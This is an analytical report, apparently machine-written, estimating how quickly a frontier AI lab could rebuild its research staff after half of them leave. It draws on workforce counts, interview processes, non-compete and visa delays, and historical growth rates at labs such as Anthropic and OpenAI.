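# How fast frontier AI labs can replace departed researchers through hiring

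## What does it take to replace a lab's researchers?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the best in the world, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Its research staff are the scientists and engineers who design, run and interpret the research behind new models, not the people who work on sales, policy and products. Suppose a frontier lab has about 1,000 research staff and 500 of them leave within a month. The lab still has money, computers and half of its researchers, and its managers want to know when it will be back to full strength.

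The numbers in the example are realistic. Anthropic had around 3,000 employees in May 2026, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart from the news site The Information. Assuming a third of them did research, the lab in the example would be about Anthropic's size.

The question became practical in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI. Key colleagues who stayed at the company endorsed the warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). A month later, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged researchers who put safety first to leave as well (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, 2026).

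### Who the research staff are

Some research jobs are much harder to fill than others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into proposing and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. To do all this, a lab needs people who choose research directions, people who take an idea through its experiments, and engineers who keep very large training runs working. Many researchers do two of these jobs at once.

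Vacancies for people who run experiments are probably the easiest to fill. An undated Anthropic job advertisement, *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, describes a typical one. (Pre-training is the first large stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text.) The engineer will design, run and analyse experiments, such as comparing how efficiently different versions of a model's architecture use computing power. Anthropic asks for a master's degree or doctorate, strong software engineering skills and some familiarity with large-scale machine learning. It prefers experience with language models but doesn't require it. Universities and ordinary technology companies produce people who fit that description, so a lab that loses experimenters can hire from well beyond its direct rivals.

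Engineers who keep large training runs working are harder to find. Such a run can occupy thousands of chips at once, and few organisations have enough chips for anyone to practise. When a run goes wrong, the fault may lie in the hardware, the network or the learning process. Chan and colleagues note that monitoring these runs depends on rules of thumb and improvised decisions. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, another undated advertisement, warns applicants of long days and of calls on evenings and weekends while a model is in production.

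Anthropic also tells applicants for the scaling post that the institutional knowledge they build will compound "in ways that can't be easily transferred". Recruiters wrote that line to attract people, which is a reason to discount it a little. But the same advertisement lists documenting systems and lessons among the duties, so the company evidently does not expect documents to capture everything. The pay also suggests that this knowledge is hard to replace. The scaling post pays up to £435,000 a year, compared with up to £270,000 for the experimenter's post in the same city, though the two advertisements may date from different times.

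Anthropic does not require applicants to have trained a large language model before. Deep expertise in large distributed computer systems is enough, and the company counts former systems engineers and quantitative finance specialists among its strong candidates. A lab can therefore recruit training engineers from outside the field, but it then needs somebody to teach them.

The people who choose research directions, deciding which ideas get the lab's computing power and which ones it drops, are the hardest to replace. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the best researchers are in extraordinarily short supply. In 2025, competition for the most elite pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Hiring them is difficult partly because good taste in research problems becomes visible only over years of choices, whereas a lab can test a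 programmer in an afternoon.

Attempts to automate research suggest what this judgement consists of. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested AI agents that had almost unlimited computing for their own reasoning and had to produce machine learning papers without help. The agents debugged code, managed their chips and ran heavy experiments, but they were weak at the work labs pay research leaders to do. They lacked a sense of which criticism to act on and what would make a result worth publishing, and they struggled to find a new approach when an experiment refuted their first hypothesis.

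This evidence may soon be out of date. The experiments came before the models that labs released in autumn 2026. Chan and colleagues also cite a study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. But picking the better of two finished ideas is a much smaller task than setting a lab's research programme. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected a period in which AI systems handle parts of a project while humans still set the overall direction, before any full automation of research.

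The lab in the example has several different shortages. It could fill every experimenter's post and still produce no new model, because no one is left who can run the final training.

### Why a mass departure is different

Every lab steadily loses researchers, and the rate at which they leave in a normal year is called ordinary attrition. If that rate is 10% (an illustrative figure), a lab of 1,000 researchers loses about eight a month. If it replaces them all, it ends the year with nine experienced researchers for every newcomer.

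Losing a whole team is a different problem, even when the team is small. If all 20 engineers who run the largest training jobs at a 1,000-person lab leave for a rival, the lab still has 980 people to conduct interviews. But perhaps none of them can tell a good training engineer from a mediocre one, or teach a new one the job.

A mass departure is the loss of a large share of a lab's research staff within weeks or a few months. It empties some teams and thins out all the others. Suppose that each hire takes 50 hours of existing researchers' time in interviews, with five hours for each of ten candidates. Under ordinary attrition, each researcher spends less than half an hour a month on interviews. If 500 of a lab's 1,000 researchers leave, replacing them takes 50 hours from each of those who remain, or about two hours a week for six months. They could manage that alone, but on average each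 must also cover the work of one departed colleague and, as the posts fill up, teach one newcomer.

These averages don't show the worst losses, because knowledge is not spread evenly. *Bus Factor In Practice* (2022) defines a software project's bus factor, or truck factor, as the smallest number of engineers who have to leave for the project to stall. It gives five as the median size of a software team. Suppose the lab has 200 teams of five, and on each team two people know things that the other three do not. If half of the lab's researchers leave at random in one month, a given team has about a one in four chance of losing both of those people, so about 50 teams stall. With ordinary attrition of 10% a year, one of the 200 teams would lose both people in the same month only about once in six years. Close colleagues tend to leave together, so both estimates probably understate how often teams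 would stall, but the difference between them is so large that this hardly matters.

Managers may not know who the crucial people are. *Bus Factor In Practice* points out that bus factor estimates based on code changes can overlook a senior engineer who writes little code but understands the project best. Many of the people who choose research directions probably fit that description.

Most of the direct evidence on what happens to a project after its key people leave comes from open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (2021) cites a finding that most open-source projects do not survive when their key developers leave and nobody replaces them. A frontier lab is in a better position because it can pay for replacements. A developer of IPython, a programming tool whose key people had salaries, said in the survey for *A Novel Approach for Estimating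 Truck Factors* (2016) that "if the four of us took off, the project would hire some more people".

That answer is reasonable for four people. It assumes that others remain who know what the new people need to learn. Asked what softens the loss of key developers, respondents to the survey most often named documentation (36 answers), followed by an active community around the project (15), then automatic tests and readable code (10 each). After a mass departure, the lab still has its documents, tests and code, but it has lost the community of colleagues.

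Former colleagues can sometimes help after they leave. *Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams* (2022) describes interviews with 27 practitioners and managers at three companies, some of whom noted that a departed developer may still be available to pass on knowledge. The interviews also suggested that a temporary absence does as much harm as a permanent one, because the expert is missing when a new problem comes up. The second point probably matters more for a lab in the middle of a training run. A fault that stops thousands of chips needs to be fixed the same night, and the person who knows how to fix it may by then work for a competitor and owe it confidentiality.

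None of these studies covers the loss of 500 people at once, but they suggest that a manager who has smoothly replaced 100 researchers a year has learned little about replacing 500 at once.

### From vacancy to working team

A replacement goes through five stages.

1. The lab finds qualified people. It needs researchers who are frontier-capable, meaning able to do research work at a frontier lab after a normal settling-in period, and the number of such people in the world sets a ceiling on what it can achieve.
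2. It persuades them to come. Most good candidates already have jobs, and after a mass departure they will want to know why their predecessors left.
3. It gets them to their first working day. Notice periods and visas take time, and some contracts forbid a leaver to work for a competitor for a while. Anthropic tells applicants that it sponsors visas but cannot do so successfully for every role and every candidate.
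4. It brings them to full productivity. A newcomer has to learn the lab's code and methods, and also what the lab has already tried and dropped, much of which nobody outside has seen.
5. It turns the new group into a team that works well together.

The time to start runs from the vacancy to the new person's first working day, and includes finding people, persuading them and bringing them in. Ramp-up time runs from that day to full productivity. Replacing researchers also means rebuilding teamwork, which has no standard measure. Anthropic describes its training engineers as working "in tight lockstep" during launches, with colleagues in both San Francisco and London, and *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* cites older research in which staff turnover harmed how teams think and perform. After a mass departure, many newcomers would join a team made up mainly of other newcomers, instead of the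 already working team that a newcomer joins under ordinary attrition.

The stages overlap, since a lab can train the people who arrived in January while it interviews candidates to start in March. But each stage takes up experienced researchers' time, which is scarce. The more time they spend interviewing, the less they have for teaching, so newcomers may take longer to become useful when a lab hires as fast as it can.

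### What counts as replaced

The managers in the example could call the 500 researchers replaced at three quite different moments.

The simplest test is whether the lab again has 1,000 research staff. Headcount is the easiest measure for outsiders to check and probably the one a lab would announce, but it can be badly misleading. If the 500 newcomers each do half as much as the people they replaced, the lab has only three quarters of its former output, and less after subtracting the time other staff spend teaching. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking the number and seniority of a lab's researchers together with the spread of their performance, which one could estimate from salaries or from how much computing power each person controls. They want to measure how far AI is automating research, but the same figures would also show how fully a lab had recovered.

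A stricter test is whether the lab has regained its research capacity, the amount of research its staff can do. Capacity usually recovers later than headcount because new hires need time to learn. But it could recover earlier if AI systems took over enough of the work that 800 people could do what 1,000 did before.

The third test is the lab's position relative to its rivals. A lab that takes a year to regain its full capacity still falls behind competitors who worked at full strength throughout, and it falls further behind if they hired the researchers it lost. But if every frontier lab lost half of its researchers in the same month, each could keep its relative position without replacing anyone.

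Recovery time here is the time until a lab's research staff regains its capacity, meaning it can do as much work as before the departure, regardless of its size. Headcount is a poor measure of recovery because it leaves out whether the new people can do the job, and competitive position is a poor one because it depends on what other companies do.

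## How many people in the world could do the work?

Estimates of how many people could do research at a frontier lab range from a couple of hundred to more than a million because they include different groups of people. The largest include anyone whose job title or online profile mentions AI, while the smallest include only people who have already trained a leading model. For the lab with 500 vacancies, the relevant figure is somewhere in between, because it needs people who can do frontier research and whom it could hire.

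### What the published counts measure

Estimates of the AI workforce can differ fifty-fold depending on the definition used. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States worked on developing AI systems in March 2026. An older definition gives nearly 28 million. Both come from CSET, a research centre on technology policy at Georgetown University. The older method counted everyone in certain occupations as an AI worker. For the newer estimate, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise advertisements for jobs that involve building AI systems. They then multiplied the share of such advertisements in each occupation by the number of people employed in it.

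Even 519,000 is far more than the number of people who could do a frontier lab's research. The most common occupations in that group are data scientist and data engineer, and it would include someone who adapts an existing model to detect fraud at a bank.

The often quoted figure of 1.2 million AI workers comes from *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025), which searched US employment records for AI keywords in job titles and descriptions. Wang, Feng and Sun had to remove 135,550 employees' records because this crude method produced false matches, such as the French "j'ai" or "CV" meaning curriculum vitae rather than computer vision. The figure covers only the US, and it counts everyone who held a matching job at any time from 2010 to 2023, not just current workers.

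*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, found about 1.6 million AI professionals among 616 million career profiles in September 2025, with China largely missing. Interface used a language model to sort the profiles into three tiers. Only the top tier works directly with deep learning, the family of methods behind modern AI. In Germany, that tier held about 17,000 of roughly 117,000 people, or 15%. If the same share held everywhere, the world outside China would have about 240,000 deep learning specialists. But the share varies a good deal, and Interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025) put it at 27% in South Korea, the highest of 31 countries.

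Counting research paper authors gives a still smaller pool. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) uses NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, which accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025. The study continues a series begun by MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank, whose *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treated authors at the 2022 conference as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers and a smaller group as the top 2%. If the smaller group is a tenth of all authors at the conference, the 2025 figure would be about 2,600 people.

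These percentages may be misleading. MacroPolo based the 20% on the conference's acceptance rate, which measures how selective it is about papers rather than researchers. A student who helped with one experiment counts as much as the person who designed the project. NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so authorship may now be less of a distinction. The count also leaves out engineers who keep training runs going but publish nothing.

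CSET also counted 217 leading researchers in the United States. It combined lists of the 100 people with the most AI papers from 2010 to 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, a measure that combines the two. This method can't count more than 300 people, so it doesn't measure how many could do frontier research. By 2022, most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired.

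The narrowest way to count these people is to include only those named as authors on papers that describe new models, since they have already done the work. Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* identifies a "key team" of 31 top contributors among the authors at DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. Ten labs with key teams of that size would have about 300 such people in total. But this count leaves out anyone who could have done the same work if a lab had hired them.

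### The claim that only one or two thousand people can do it

People in the industry often say that only one or two thousand people in the world can do frontier research. That figure doesn't come from any of these counts and seems to rest on executives' impressions. The Blaze, an American news outlet, quoted the entrepreneur Naveen Rao as saying that perhaps "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise to train the most advanced models, though he has given a different figure elsewhere. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) reported that Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke in August 2025 of "many thousands of people" capable of key discoveries on the way to superintelligence.

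Altman had some reason to play down the scarcity, since competitors were bidding for OpenAI's staff at the time. But both men may be roughly right, because Rao was describing people who already have the expertise, while Altman was describing people who could make discoveries given the opportunity. A lab that has lost half of its researchers needs a few people with existing expertise quickly, and can fill many of its other posts from the group Altman described.

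### A worked estimate

The table below estimates how many experienced people the lab in the example could hope to hire, starting from the authors at NeurIPS 2025 and narrowing them down. Only two inputs are data: the number of authors, and the Carnegie Endowment's finding that 41% of them work in China. The rest are assumptions, so the table has three columns.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
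| Authors at NeurIPS 2025 | 25,677 | 25,677 | 25,677 |
| Share who have worked hands-on with large models | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Authors with that experience | 2,600 | 5,100 | 10,300 |
| Equally experienced people who don't publish, per author | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| All experienced people | 3,900 | 10,300 | 20,500 |
| Of these, outside China (59%) | 2,300 | 6,100 | 12,100 |
| After subtracting the lab's own 1,000, including leavers | 1,300 | 5,100 | 11,100 |
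| Share able and willing to move within a year | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| **People the lab could hire** | **130** | **1,000** | **3,300** |

The middle column's estimate of 10,300 experienced people passes a rough check, since ten labs with 1,000 research staff each would employ about that many. The share able and willing to move is the hardest number to defend, because it depends on visas, contracts, family ties, job satisfaction and moral objections.

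In the middle case, the lab would have to recruit half of the world's experienced people who were open to a move, while every other lab was also trying to recruit them. In the low case, it couldn't replace all 500 with experienced people even if every candidate accepted. Doing so looks like an ordinary hiring campaign only in the high case, where the lab would need about one in seven candidates.

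But the lab doesn't need experienced people in every post. Suppose 100 of the 500 vacancies are for people who choose research directions or run the largest training jobs, and the other 400 are for experimenters. The lab then needs to hire one in ten of the experienced candidates in the middle case, which is hard but possible, and still needs 100 of the 130 in the low case. It can look for the 400 experimenters in a much larger population.

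### When the candidates already work for rivals

Most people with this experience got it at a lab, so most of the candidates work for competitors. Hiring in AI has also become more concentrated. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, tracked moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The 10% of firms that hired the most accounted for 73% of those moves in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. Their data cover AI jobs of all kinds and end before the recent boom, and hiring outside AI was even more concentrated. They also found that the leading firms in AI hiring lose their places unusually often, so a lab that has been good at attracting researchers can't count on staying so. In the United States, about 27% of the firms at the centre of the network lost that position each year, compared with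 about 10% for other kinds of work.

When a lab hires from a rival, the rival has a vacancy. If labs fill 70% of their vacancies from one another and the rest from outside, 500 initial vacancies lead to 350 at other labs, then 245 more, and so on. The total number of hires is *N*/(1 − *p*), where *N* is the number of initial vacancies and *p* is the share filled from other labs. Here that is 500/0.3, or about 1,670. The labs together still need 500 people from outside to return to their former size, however many times people move between them.

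One lab can therefore recover quickly by hiring researchers from others, which passes the shortage on to them. This works best for a lab that candidates prefer to its rivals, and they may not prefer one that half of its researchers have just quit. Rivals will also try to retain their own researchers, and may keep recruiting from the 500 who stayed.

A lab will find it harder to replace 500 leavers if they all quit frontier research, as Bengio urged safety-minded researchers to do, than if they all join rivals. If they quit, the labs together have 500 fewer experienced people and just as many posts. If they join rivals, their experience stays in the industry, and rivals that had planned to hire 500 people anyway no longer need to, so the lab faces less competition for everyone else. However, leavers who join rivals do more harm to the lab's competitive position.

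Losses are much harder to replace when they hit several labs at once. If three labs with 1,000 researchers each lost half of them, and everyone who left quit the field, the labs would have 1,500 vacancies. Hiring from one another would not reduce that total. On the middle assumptions, about 3,100 experienced people work outside both China and the three labs, and about 600 of them are open to a move. To fill every vacancy, the labs would have to hire at least 900 people who work in China or have no large-model experience.

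### New entrants

New doctorates are the most obvious outside source of researchers, and there are few of them. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (January 2025) counted 205 doctorates in artificial intelligence and 1,484 in computer science from American universities in 2022. The lab's 500 vacancies equal about 30% of the combined total, and many of the computer scientists will have worked on something other than AI. The number of doctorates in fields relevant to AI software grew by 2.9% a year from 2015 to 2022, while advertisements for AI software jobs grew by 31.7% a year.

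More recent figures suggest the American supply may shrink. Interface reports that arrivals of Indian students in the United States fell by 46% in the latest year, and arrivals of Chinese students by 26%. Non-citizens earned 59% of AI-related doctorates there in 2022, according to the Council of Economic Advisers, so a fall of that size matters, though it will take several years to affect the number of graduates. In a September 2026 report on American science and engineering talent, Zegart and Johnston warned that the country's advantages over China were narrowing rapidly.

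Degree counts leave out some people who could do the work, because labs do not always require a degree. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that OpenAI has hired researchers just out of high school.

Labs already hire academics too. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) worries that as professors and students leave for the labs, society will lose the expertise to govern what the labs build. A professor who joins a lab also stops supervising doctoral students, so the lab gains one researcher now, but the field and the labs that recruit from it may lose several later. That is unlikely to deter a manager with 500 vacancies. Start-ups can supply whole teams that already work well together, usually at a high price.

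The largest pool of potential researchers is people who already have technical jobs and could retrain. Interface counts more than four software and data professionals for every deep learning specialist in Germany, and argues that employers can train such people for specialist work fairly efficiently. Mathematicians and physicists are also candidates, as are the systems engineers and finance specialists whom Anthropic already considers.

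American workers change fields fairly readily. Of those who changed jobs in 2025, 38.5% also moved to a different category of work, up from 35% in 2019, according to Learning News' *AI hiring drives rise in career switching*. People moved into AI jobs from research, analysis and engineering. Revelio Labs (2026), the workforce data company that produced these figures, found that about 18% of moves into AI jobs from other careers were within the same company, compared with 28% of all career changes.

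Internal moves are especially useful after a mass departure. The lab in the example would have about 2,000 employees outside research, including engineers who already know its code and its people. Moving 100 of them into research would fill a fifth of the vacancies without outside interviews, but would leave gaps in product teams. These engineers could probably run experiments soon, but not choose research directions.

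### Researchers in China

The worked estimate leaves out everyone in China, which is a large omission. The Carnegie Endowment found that 41% of NeurIPS 2025 authors worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022. Many researchers in China have also worked on models close to the best in the world, and few people outside China and the American labs have that experience.

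American employers still attract Chinese researchers, but less reliably than before. Among NeurIPS authors with a first degree from a Chinese university, 69% worked in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. KrASIA, a business news site, reported that Chinese companies had set up booths at NeurIPS to recruit people back from abroad. It also reported that Yao Shunyu, a prominent OpenAI researcher, had moved to the Chinese technology company Tencent.

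Chinese researchers who have settled in the United States mostly stay. Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up on 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. According to KrASIA, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere.

Two sources seem to disagree about the recent trend in Chinese-trained AI talent in the United States. Interface found that the share of AI workers in the country who had trained in China fell from 10.6% to 7.7% between April 2024 and September 2025. Carnegie Endowment found that among NeurIPS authors working in the United States, the share with first degrees from China rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. The most likely explanation is that they measured different people over different periods. Elite researchers may still be coming and staying while the wider Chinese-trained workforce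 shrinks. The elite figure matters more to a frontier lab, but some of the students who no longer come would have become elite researchers in the 2030s.

Even researchers with American experience may be hard to recruit from China. Johnston and Zegart (2026), in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, identified 80 DeepSeek contributors who had held an American affiliation at some point. They were the most accomplished group in the study, averaging 4,108 citations each. Most of them now work in China, and a lab would have to persuade them to return to the United States, obtain visas for them and satisfy itself that hiring from a Chinese competitor posed no security risk.

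Under the middle assumptions, about 4,200 people in China have large-model experience. If the lab could hire one in twenty of them, it would gain about 210 researchers, enough to fill two fifths of its vacancies.

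## How long does it take to get a new researcher to their first day?

A researcher at one Californian AI company can probably start at another about ten weeks after a vacancy opens. A researcher at Google DeepMind in London may have to wait a year, and one who needs an American work visa can wait longer. A lab with 500 vacancies must also assess thousands of candidates after losing many of the people who could judge them.

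### From vacancy to offer

A lab finds candidates through applications, its own recruiters and its staff's contacts. It approaches people directly for the most senior posts. *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists Microsoft's president of AI platform and co-founders of OpenAI and xAI among the people Anthropic had recruited by July. Such people seldom answer advertisements, and a lab may pursue them for months before they agree to talk about a job.

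According to OpenAI's interview guide, applicants can expect to hear back about a week after applying. Those who pass have introductory calls and a skills test, which may be a shared programming session or a take-home task. The final interviews take four to six hours with four to six staff, spread over one or two days, and a decision follows within about a week. If the calls and the test take a week each, the process takes four to six weeks from application to decision.

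Work tests save interviewers' time, but AI has made them less reliable. Tristan Hume, who designed a take-home test for Anthropic's performance engineers (the people who make models run efficiently on chips), wrote in January 2026 that more than 1,000 candidates had taken it. Hume had to redesign the test because Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human candidates within the two-hour limit. If a lab can no longer trust a take-home test, an experienced engineer has to spend an afternoon watching candidates work.

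Labs are also looking for qualities that are harder to test. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment over technical expertise and the ability to implement an idea. An interviewer needs to have run experiments to judge whether a candidate would abandon a failing one at the right moment.

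References, background checks and negotiation might add another two weeks. Security vetting matters more at a frontier lab than at most software companies, because a new researcher may gain access to a model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. A lab in a hurry could let new hires start on less sensitive work while it finishes its checks.

### From offer to first day

American employees can usually leave at short notice, and two weeks is customary. British contracts for senior staff often require three months.

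A non-compete clause, which bars a departing employee from working for a competitor for a fixed time, can delay the first day much longer. Employers sometimes achieve the same result with garden leave, a paid period after resignation in which the person may not work for a competitor. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used paid non-competes in Britain, lasting six months for some researchers on its Gemini models and up to a year for some senior researchers. English courts enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than the employer needs to protect a legitimate interest. In November 2025, the British government began consulting on reforms ranging from a cap on the length of non-competes to a ban.

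California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, has long treated employee non-competes as void. Since January 2024 its law has also covered contracts signed in other states or countries. A DeepMind researcher who moved from London to San Francisco might escape their non-compete, but an English court could still rule against them, and few people would want to start a job with that dispute unresolved. Rules vary in other US states. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationally in 2024, but a court in Texas struck down the rule before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025.

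Without non-competes, Californian companies rely on trade-secret law. Californian courts won't keep someone out of a job merely because they know a former employer's secrets, so the employer needs evidence that the person took or used them. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging the engineer had copied confidential files. A judge temporarily barred the engineer from working on generative AI there. In September, xAI sued OpenAI, claiming OpenAI had recruited its staff to obtain trade secrets. A federal judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because it did not show misconduct by OpenAI, but allowed xAI to amend it.

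Such suits can stop an individual from starting, but labs have kept hiring one another's staff. A lab would probably worry about them more if it hired 50 people from one rival in a month. Its lawyers would want each new hire to confirm that they had brought no files, and might keep some hires off projects close to their old work. These precautions add days rather than months.

Visas cause longer delays. Most employers share an annual limit of 85,000 H-1Bs, the main American visa for skilled workers. The government holds a lottery in March for jobs that start in October. Since 2026 the lottery has favoured higher-paid jobs, which helps AI researchers. A candidate abroad who receives an offer in April, just after the lottery, still can't start on this visa for 18 months.

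In September 2025 President Trump imposed, initially for a year, a $100,000 payment for each new H-1B worker coming from abroad. That is a small sum for a frontier lab, and the payment did not apply to people already in the United States who were changing employer or moving from a student visa. Someone who already holds an H-1B can usually start a new job as soon as the new employer files the paperwork, so the H-1B lottery has little effect on hiring from rivals.

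A lab can sponsor its strongest candidates for the O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability that has no annual limit. For an extra fee, the immigration service decides within 15 business days, but preparing the evidence and getting a consulate appointment can take much longer. A lab with a London office can also employ people there. Britain usually decides skilled-worker applications from abroad within three weeks.

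Candidates in China may be unable to leave. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving while officials reviewed its sale to Meta. The reported restrictions apply to particular people and companies and are not a general ban on emigration, but they affect the researchers a frontier lab would most want. Chinese law also allows non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays compensation.

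The table adds up these delays for five candidates. Each total includes an assumed six weeks to find and assess the candidate and two weeks for references and an offer. For the London researchers, the notice period is assumed to count towards the non-compete, as contracts often provide.

| Candidate | Wait after accepting | Time to start |
|---|---|---|
| Works for a Californian rival | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
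| Lives abroad, gets an O-1 visa | 13 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Works at DeepMind in London, six-month non-compete | 26 weeks | 34 weeks |
| Works at DeepMind in London, one-year non-compete | 52 weeks | 60 weeks |
| Lives abroad, needs an H-1B and accepts in April | 78 weeks | 86 weeks |

A lab that needs people quickly will therefore recruit first from companies near its own offices. This makes the pool it can hire from smaller than the worldwide one for the first six months and concentrates its hiring on a few rivals.

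Labs increasingly want experienced candidates, who face most of these obstacles. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the full version of Anthropic's employment study, junior people fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. About a third of the company's machine-learning managers reported hiring less because of AI. New graduates have no non-compete or notice period, so a lab that hired more of them could fill some posts sooner.

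### How fast labs have grown

Labs have hired quickly despite these delays. The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 people during 2023, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. Cohere, a smaller developer of language models, grew from 150 to 275. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

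The table shows these figures as monthly net growth (hires minus leavers), assuming that the 2023 counts date from the end of November.

| Lab and period | Employees | People added per month | Monthly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 85 to 300 | 20 | 12% |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 375 to 770 | 40 | 7% |
| Cohere, 2023 | 150 to 275 | 11 | 6% |
| Anthropic, December 2023 to December 2024 | 300 to 940 | 49 | 9% |
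| Anthropic, January 2025 to September 2026 | 940 to 5,300 | 208 | 9% |

Anthropic added ten times as many people a month in the last period as in 2023, but it grew slightly more slowly relative to its size. This would be expected if the number of existing staff limits hiring, since a larger company has more people who can interview candidates and more acquaintances to approach. But the available work and the money to pay for it also grew with the company, so the pattern doesn't prove that interviewers were the limit.

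The latest growth may be even faster than the table shows. Palazzolo's organisation chart put Anthropic at around 3,000 employees in May 2026, which would mean it added about 500 people a month over the summer. But that was a round figure from outside the company, and a small error in it would change the monthly rate a lot.

The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that OpenAI also intended to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, or by roughly 390 people a month.

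Many of these people don't do research. Token Runner quotes Anthropic as saying that its headcount tripled in a year and hiring in sales, finance and recruiting outpaced technical hiring. The technical share of staff fell from 61% to 56%. If the share fell over that same year, Anthropic had about 1,080 technical staff in September 2025 and 2,970 a year later, a gain of nearly 160 a month.

Technical staff include engineers who build products, so the number of new researchers is smaller still. If a third of all employees do research, as in the example lab, researchers make up about 60% of the technical staff. Anthropic would then have added about 95 researchers a month, though the true figure could easily be 60 or 120.

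Anthropic's technical staff grew by about 9% a month. If the example lab grew at that rate from its 500 remaining researchers, it would be back to 1,000 after eight months, adding about 45 people in the first month and 80 in the last. At Cohere's rate of 6%, it would take a year. Eight months is an optimistic estimate, because Anthropic grew at 9% while its staff were choosing to stay and many outsiders wanted to join, whereas half of the example lab's researchers have just left.

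### What Anthropic has told investors

The total of 5,300 comes from the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026. American companies file this document before they first sell shares to the public. The total covers the whole company, so the research figures above depend on the employment study and on assumptions.

According to EconoTimes, the filing also lists personnel expenses of $3.15 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly six times as much as a year earlier, an increase that Anthropic linked to headcount. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, noted that the company held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A shortage of money would therefore not slow its hiring, at least at first.

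About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 cover risks to its business, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan picked out the reputation of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as one of the most striking risks. Anthropic also warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. This is relevant to a mass departure because staff with this concern have a reason to leave that higher pay does not remove.

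Anthropic also warned investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". This may reduce the number of people a lab has to replace, but a lab short of experienced staff would have fewer people to notice when a model does the work badly.

### How many people leave in a normal year

A lab has to replace its usual departures as well as the 500. The best comparison of retention across labs comes from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles. In May 2025 it reported that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

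If people left at a steady rate over those two years, Anthropic lost about 11% a year, DeepMind 12%, OpenAI 18% and Meta 20%. A lab with 1,000 researchers would lose about nine a month at Anthropic's rate and 17 at Meta's. SignalFire's figures cover more than research staff and predate the bidding for researchers in the summer of 2025, so current rates for researchers could be quite different.

Most of Anthropic's employees have been there for less than two years, so a two-year figure does not describe them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reported the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that half had been there for less than about nine months. The company has not published a figure, but the estimate is plausible. A company that triples in a year at a steady rate doubles in seven and a half months, so even if nobody left, half of its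 staff would have been there for less time than that.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. As employees become free to sell their shares, some will be able to afford to leave, so a retention rate from the company's private years may overstate how many will stay.

The example lab would take longer to recover its headcount if more researchers left. Suppose it normally loses 1% of its researchers a month and grows by 9% a month after replacing them. If monthly losses rise to 3% because the remaining staff are overworked or have lost confidence, growth falls to 7%, and the lab takes ten months rather than eight to get back to 1,000 researchers.

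### Why a mass departure slows hiring itself

Recruiters can arrange interviews and negotiate offers, but researchers have to judge the candidates, so a mass departure leaves the lab with more posts to fill and fewer researchers to assess applicants.

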